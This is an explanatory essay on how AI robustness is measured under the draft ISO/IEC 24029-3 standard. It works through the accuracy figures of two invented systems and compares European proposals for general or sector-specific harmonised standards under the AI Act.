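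Statistical reliability engineering deals with failures that are too rare for ordinary sampling. If the critical probability is 1 in 10,000, a developer testing random perturbations must try about 30,000 without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets it. One method that ISO/IEC cites is faster because it searches in stages. The developer might perturb a photo in 1,000 ways, keep the tenth that came closest to changing the answer, and create 1,000 new copies similar to those. If the developer does this three times, and a tenth of the copies in the fourth round change the answer, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, from only 4,000 copies. The result is an estimate rather than a proof, because the search can miss failures unlike the near misses it followed.

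ISO/IEC puts measures of a model's uncertainty under the same heading. With one of these, Monte Carlo dropout, the developer repeats a prediction many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and treats a small spread in the answers as a sign of robustness. A small spread is weak evidence that a robustness goal has been met, because a model can give nearly the same answer every time for a clear photo and still get a blurred one wrong.

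The separability method estimates how far an input is from the nearest error. The developer samples many points around the input, records how steeply the scores change at each one, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope nearby. The result is like a certified radius but without the guarantee. If the top two scores are 3 apart, an estimated slope of 6 gives a safe distance of 0.5, but if the steepest slope is really 10, the safe distance is only 0.3. ISO/IEC recommends the method only for comparing models, which is sensible given that the estimated distance can be too large.

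A related measure, curvature, describes how sharply the path of a network's outputs bends as an input gradually changes, such as a photo getting darker. If the path is nearly straight, a small change has a predictable effect, but if it bends sharply, a slightly darker photo can produce a very different answer. The method assumes that realistic inputs form a smooth surface within the much larger space of possible inputs. ISO/IEC again recommends it only for comparisons, so a buyer could learn which of two models is smoother, but not whether either is good enough.

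Several rules in the draft limit the developer's freedom. The developer has to check each part of the domain against its own threshold, test meaningful combinations of perturbations, and keep the same thresholds when monitoring the system after release. But the rule on timing has a gap. The developer should set thresholds before design begins, though a developer who hasn't may still set them during development, after a baseline test of the system. By then the developer may know that accuracy falls by six points in noise, and can choose a limit of seven as long as the documentation contains a justification.

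Finland's standards body stopped taking comments on the ISO/IEC draft on 6 April 2026. The British version, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), is also a draft for comment. It is unclear whether ISO/IEC has since published the standard or changed its rules on thresholds.

### Two systems and two verdicts

Even when testers are honest and have plenty of data, whether a system counts as robust depends on the measure used. The table gives the accuracy of two invented systems in normal conditions and under three perturbations, and how often each perturbation occurs in use.

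| | Normal | A (60% of cases) | B (30%) | C (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 94% | 93% | 92% | 70% |
| System Y | 88% | 86% | 85% | 84% |

X's average accuracy under perturbation is 0.6 × 93 + 0.3 × 92 + 0.1 × 70 = 90.4%, and Y's is 85.5%, so X is better on average. But X's accuracy drops 3.6 points from normal conditions (94 − 90.4), while Y's drops only 2.5. Y is also better in the worst case, with 84% against 70%.

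A standard that required an average accuracy of at least 90% would pass X and fail Y, while one that allowed an average drop of at most 3 points would do the reverse. Both rules sound reasonable, and a developer could include either in a robustness goal.

Even if the standard prescribes performance drop as the metric, the choice of limits can change which system passes, because the draft lets each condition have its own limit. X loses 1, 2 and 24 points in the three conditions, and Y loses 2, 3 and 4. Only Y passes if the limit is 5 points in every condition, but only X passes if the limits are 2.5, 2.5 and 25 points. The developer of X would have to justify the limit of 25, perhaps by arguing that the third condition, C, is rare.

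Whether that argument is sound depends on how serious the errors are. In 1,000 cases, X makes 96 errors and Y makes 145, but 30 of X's errors occur in C, compared with 16 of Y's. If all errors are equally serious, as they might be in a parcel depot, X is the better choice. Y is better if an error in C is more than 4.5 times as serious as one in A or B. That could be true if C stands for driving in fog, or for X-rays taken at the bedside because patients are too ill to get up.

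### Regret and satisficing

People who plan reservoirs and flood defences can't calculate a weighted average like the 90.4% above, because they have to decide decades ahead without knowing how likely each future climate is. They call this deep uncertainty. Two other kinds of measure don't need probabilities.

Regret is the difference between an option's result in some condition and the best result that any available option would have achieved there. X is the better system in A and B, so its regret is zero in both. In C, its regret is 84 − 70 = 14 points. Y's regret is 7 points in A, 7 in B and zero in C. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose Y.

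A satisficing measure counts the conditions in which a system performs well enough. If the minimum is 80%, Y succeeds in all three conditions and X in two. If it is 90%, X still succeeds in two, but Y succeeds in none. This is probably the easiest measure to explain to the public, but whoever sets the minimum also determines which system ranks higher.

Regret would be a strange basis for a legal pass mark, since a product could lose its approval when a competitor improved. Suppose another company starts selling a system that is right 100% of the time in B and 60% of the time in A and C. Y's regret in B rises from 7 to 15 points, which is more than X's maximum of 14, so Y falls behind X although neither system has changed. A buyer choosing among the products on sale may well want this information.

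McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain why such measures rank options differently. Anyone calculating one must choose whether to use the results themselves or the regret, which conditions to include, and how to combine them. Measures that share most of these choices tend to produce similar rankings. Average regret, for example, always produces the same ranking as average accuracy, because both include every condition and weight it by its frequency. Worst-case accuracy includes only one condition, so its ranking can easily differ from theirs. They tested this explanation on plans for Adelaide's water supply, a regulated lake in Italy, and flood protection on an invented river modelled on the Rhine, and their findings supported it.

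They advise choosing a measure according to the decision and how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Rankings also change less from one measure to another when one option does better in most conditions. If Y had beaten X in A and B as well, it would have scored better on average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and regret. A general standard could therefore require developers to calculate several measures. The choice of measure hardly matters if they all rank the same option first. Otherwise, the developer has to explain which errors matter most.

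### How much should a European standard specify?

In the EU, a provider who follows a harmonised standard can get a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the corresponding duty in the AI Act. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard against the AI Act before referring to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only after that reference is published. Providers may use other methods, but they have to show that those methods satisfy Article 15.

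In May 2023 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the European Commission's request for AI standards, M/593. The request treats accuracy and robustness as separate items, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the request calls for standards that address risks common to AI systems in general and, where relevant, specifications for particular fields and uses. The specifications must be concrete and verifiable, and include testing procedures. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

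In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, argued for a small number of standards with core requirements for all sectors. It accepts additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. The JRC doubts that standards can prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system. It wants them to set criteria for choosing robustness measures and to specify the conditions in which developers test and report. For accuracy, it wants general requirements that make providers show that their metrics and thresholds are appropriate. Such a standard would leave providers to set their own pass marks and give rules for justifying them.

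This position is sensible, because a committee would need many years to find the right threshold for every hiring tool and tumour detector. But the JRC also considers a large number of vague requirements highly counterproductive, and documents that contain only recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. The JRC therefore wants the requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for a provider to know how to apply them to a given product.

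Tamponi and colleagues object that this asks for standards that are both general and specific, which they consider hardly feasible. They propose several layers instead. General standards would set out shared terms and principles. Standards for each field would identify its risks and list the perturbations that matter for each use, type of data and model, along with their causes and remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods and describe their experience, but their contributions would serve only as information until the standards bodies officially updated the repository.

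For tuberculosis software, the general layer might define the performance drop, and the medical layer might require tests on other scanners and populations. The repository could hold suitable sets of X-rays and the drops other developers measured on them. A new developer would still have to choose a limit, but could not present a drop of 0.15 in AUROC as normal if most competitors' software dropped by 0.05.

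The two sides are closer than they seem. The JRC expects its core standards to refer to other documents for details on particular types of system, which is already a simple form of layering, and Tamponi and colleagues keep the general standards. They differ mainly over whether the need for a sector standard still has to be shown. The JRC would add one only where it is needed, while Tamponi and colleagues think robustness depends so much on context that the need is already clear.

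### Where the European standard stands

Neither approach has produced a European robustness standard yet. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025 with a later one. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. The 2026 date is more plausible, because the update came only two months before August 2025, but both dates have passed.

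In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards. They include fewer stages before publication and a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts, according to the law firm CMS. Several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus. The newsletter adamleonsmith says another cause of delay is that the Commission has asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. Robustness is plausibly one of these areas, because researchers still disagree about which tests can replace others.

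Robustness and accuracy were originally going to share a standard, prEN 18229-2, which DIN, the German standards body, lists in its *AI trustworthiness framework* with a starting date of May 2025. The standard was meant to combine general requirements with a method for adapting them to particular fields, which would have gone some way towards the layered approach. By July 2026, however, part 2 of the series dealt with transparency, as *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows. DIN now lists accuracy as part 4 and robustness as part 5, both with a starting date of 4 August 2026. The Spanish guide from AESIA directs readers to part 2 for robustness, so a developer who looks it up now will find a draft on transparency.

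Under the original AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, two days before the robustness project's new starting date. Legislators postponed them before they took effect, partly because the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

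By October 2026 one harmonised standard for the Act was available, EN 18286, on quality management. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers a provider's internal procedures. A company could therefore follow the standard fully and still have no presumption that its product is robust enough.

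Providers may get some help before then from regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system in realistic conditions under an authority's supervision. Each member state should have at least one running by 2 August 2027. Tamponi and colleagues want separate sandboxes for different fields, because one facility can hardly have the data and equipment to test both a hiring tool and an X-ray model.

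### Few standards or many?

The JRC's approach creates less work for the committees. Portail Qualité counted 35 standards under development by the European AI committee in July 2026, and the committee was behind schedule on the most urgent ones. The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and a single area can contain very different systems. For example, employment includes both software that screens job applications and software that monitors workers, and the two need different tests.

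A general standard saves committees work, but it shifts that work to providers. Every maker of tuberculosis software has to decide which scanners to test and how large a drop in performance is acceptable, then defend its answer to an authority. If 40 companies each spent €50,000 on this, they would spend €2 million on 40 separate answers to a question that one committee could have settled. Small companies would suffer most, since they are the least likely to have a statistician who can do the work.

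Developers can game either kind of standard. Under a general standard, the developer of system X can set a goal for average accuracy, the developer of system Y can set one for average drop, and both will pass. A sector standard would prevent this by prescribing the measure. But developers can train their models for a fixed public test, and that training may not help much in other conditions. Models trained on artificial blur improved little on new photos. The repository has a similar weakness, because providers have most reason to propose tests that their own products pass. The standards bodies could reduce this risk by accepting a test only if it comes with results from several companies' systems, including some that failed.

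A sector standard also moves the choice of pass mark from the provider to a committee, so the committee's membership matters. According to the JRC, M/593 requires measures to help small companies and representatives of society take part. A document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes a complainant's questions to the Commission about the range of experts on the AI committee and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, calls for more openness. If outsiders can't find out why a committee chose a limit of 5%, they have little more reason to trust it than one the provider chose.

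Fragmentation is a serious objection to having many standards. Aviation engineers and ISO/IEC already mean different things by "global robustness", and more committees could create more conflicts. Software that transcribes emergency calls and flags possible strokes might fall under one standard for speech and another for medicine, with different limits for the same background noise. Tamponi and colleagues reply that sector standards will not cause fragmentation if they build on the general ones. That should keep vocabulary consistent, but it won't stop two committees from choosing different limits. Different limits are sometimes right, because a misheard word can do more harm in an emergency call than in a subtitle. For systems that belong to two fields, applying the stricter limit would avoid most conflicts.

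Detailed standards also become obsolete sooner. For example, ISO/IEC's draft suggests measuring adversarial robustness with methods such as projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method. The latter dates from 2014 and takes only one step towards a harmful input, so a developer who used it alone could follow the draft and still report a far too favourable score. The standards bodies could replace a weak attack in a repository within weeks, while revising a standard usually takes years. But a harder test changes the meaning of the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50%, a model that keeps 60% accuracy under the old attack and 45% under the new one would go from passing to failing. A repository would therefore need dated editions, so that providers know which one applies to their product.

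The JRC's approach costs less and causes less fragmentation, while the layered one is better at preventing developers from choosing an easy goal. For robustness, preventing easy goals should probably count most. A general standard can establish that a developer set a goal in advance, tested enough cases and met the goal, but a system that meets a very weak goal also passes. Sector standards could prevent this in a few pages for each field, by naming the conditions that every test must include, the measure and a minimum level of performance, and leaving the rest to the general standard.

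In the meantime, a general standard could require providers to publish their results for each condition, along with the number of tests and how often they expect the condition to occur. The same requirement could apply to a system that reads X-rays and one that ranks employees. Anyone can calculate every measure in this section from the eight accuracy figures for X and Y and the three frequencies. A clinic where C occurs in half of all cases, and A remains twice as common as B, could work out that X would be right only about 81% of the time and Y about 85%. It would choose Y, even if both products had passed and X had the higher advertised average.
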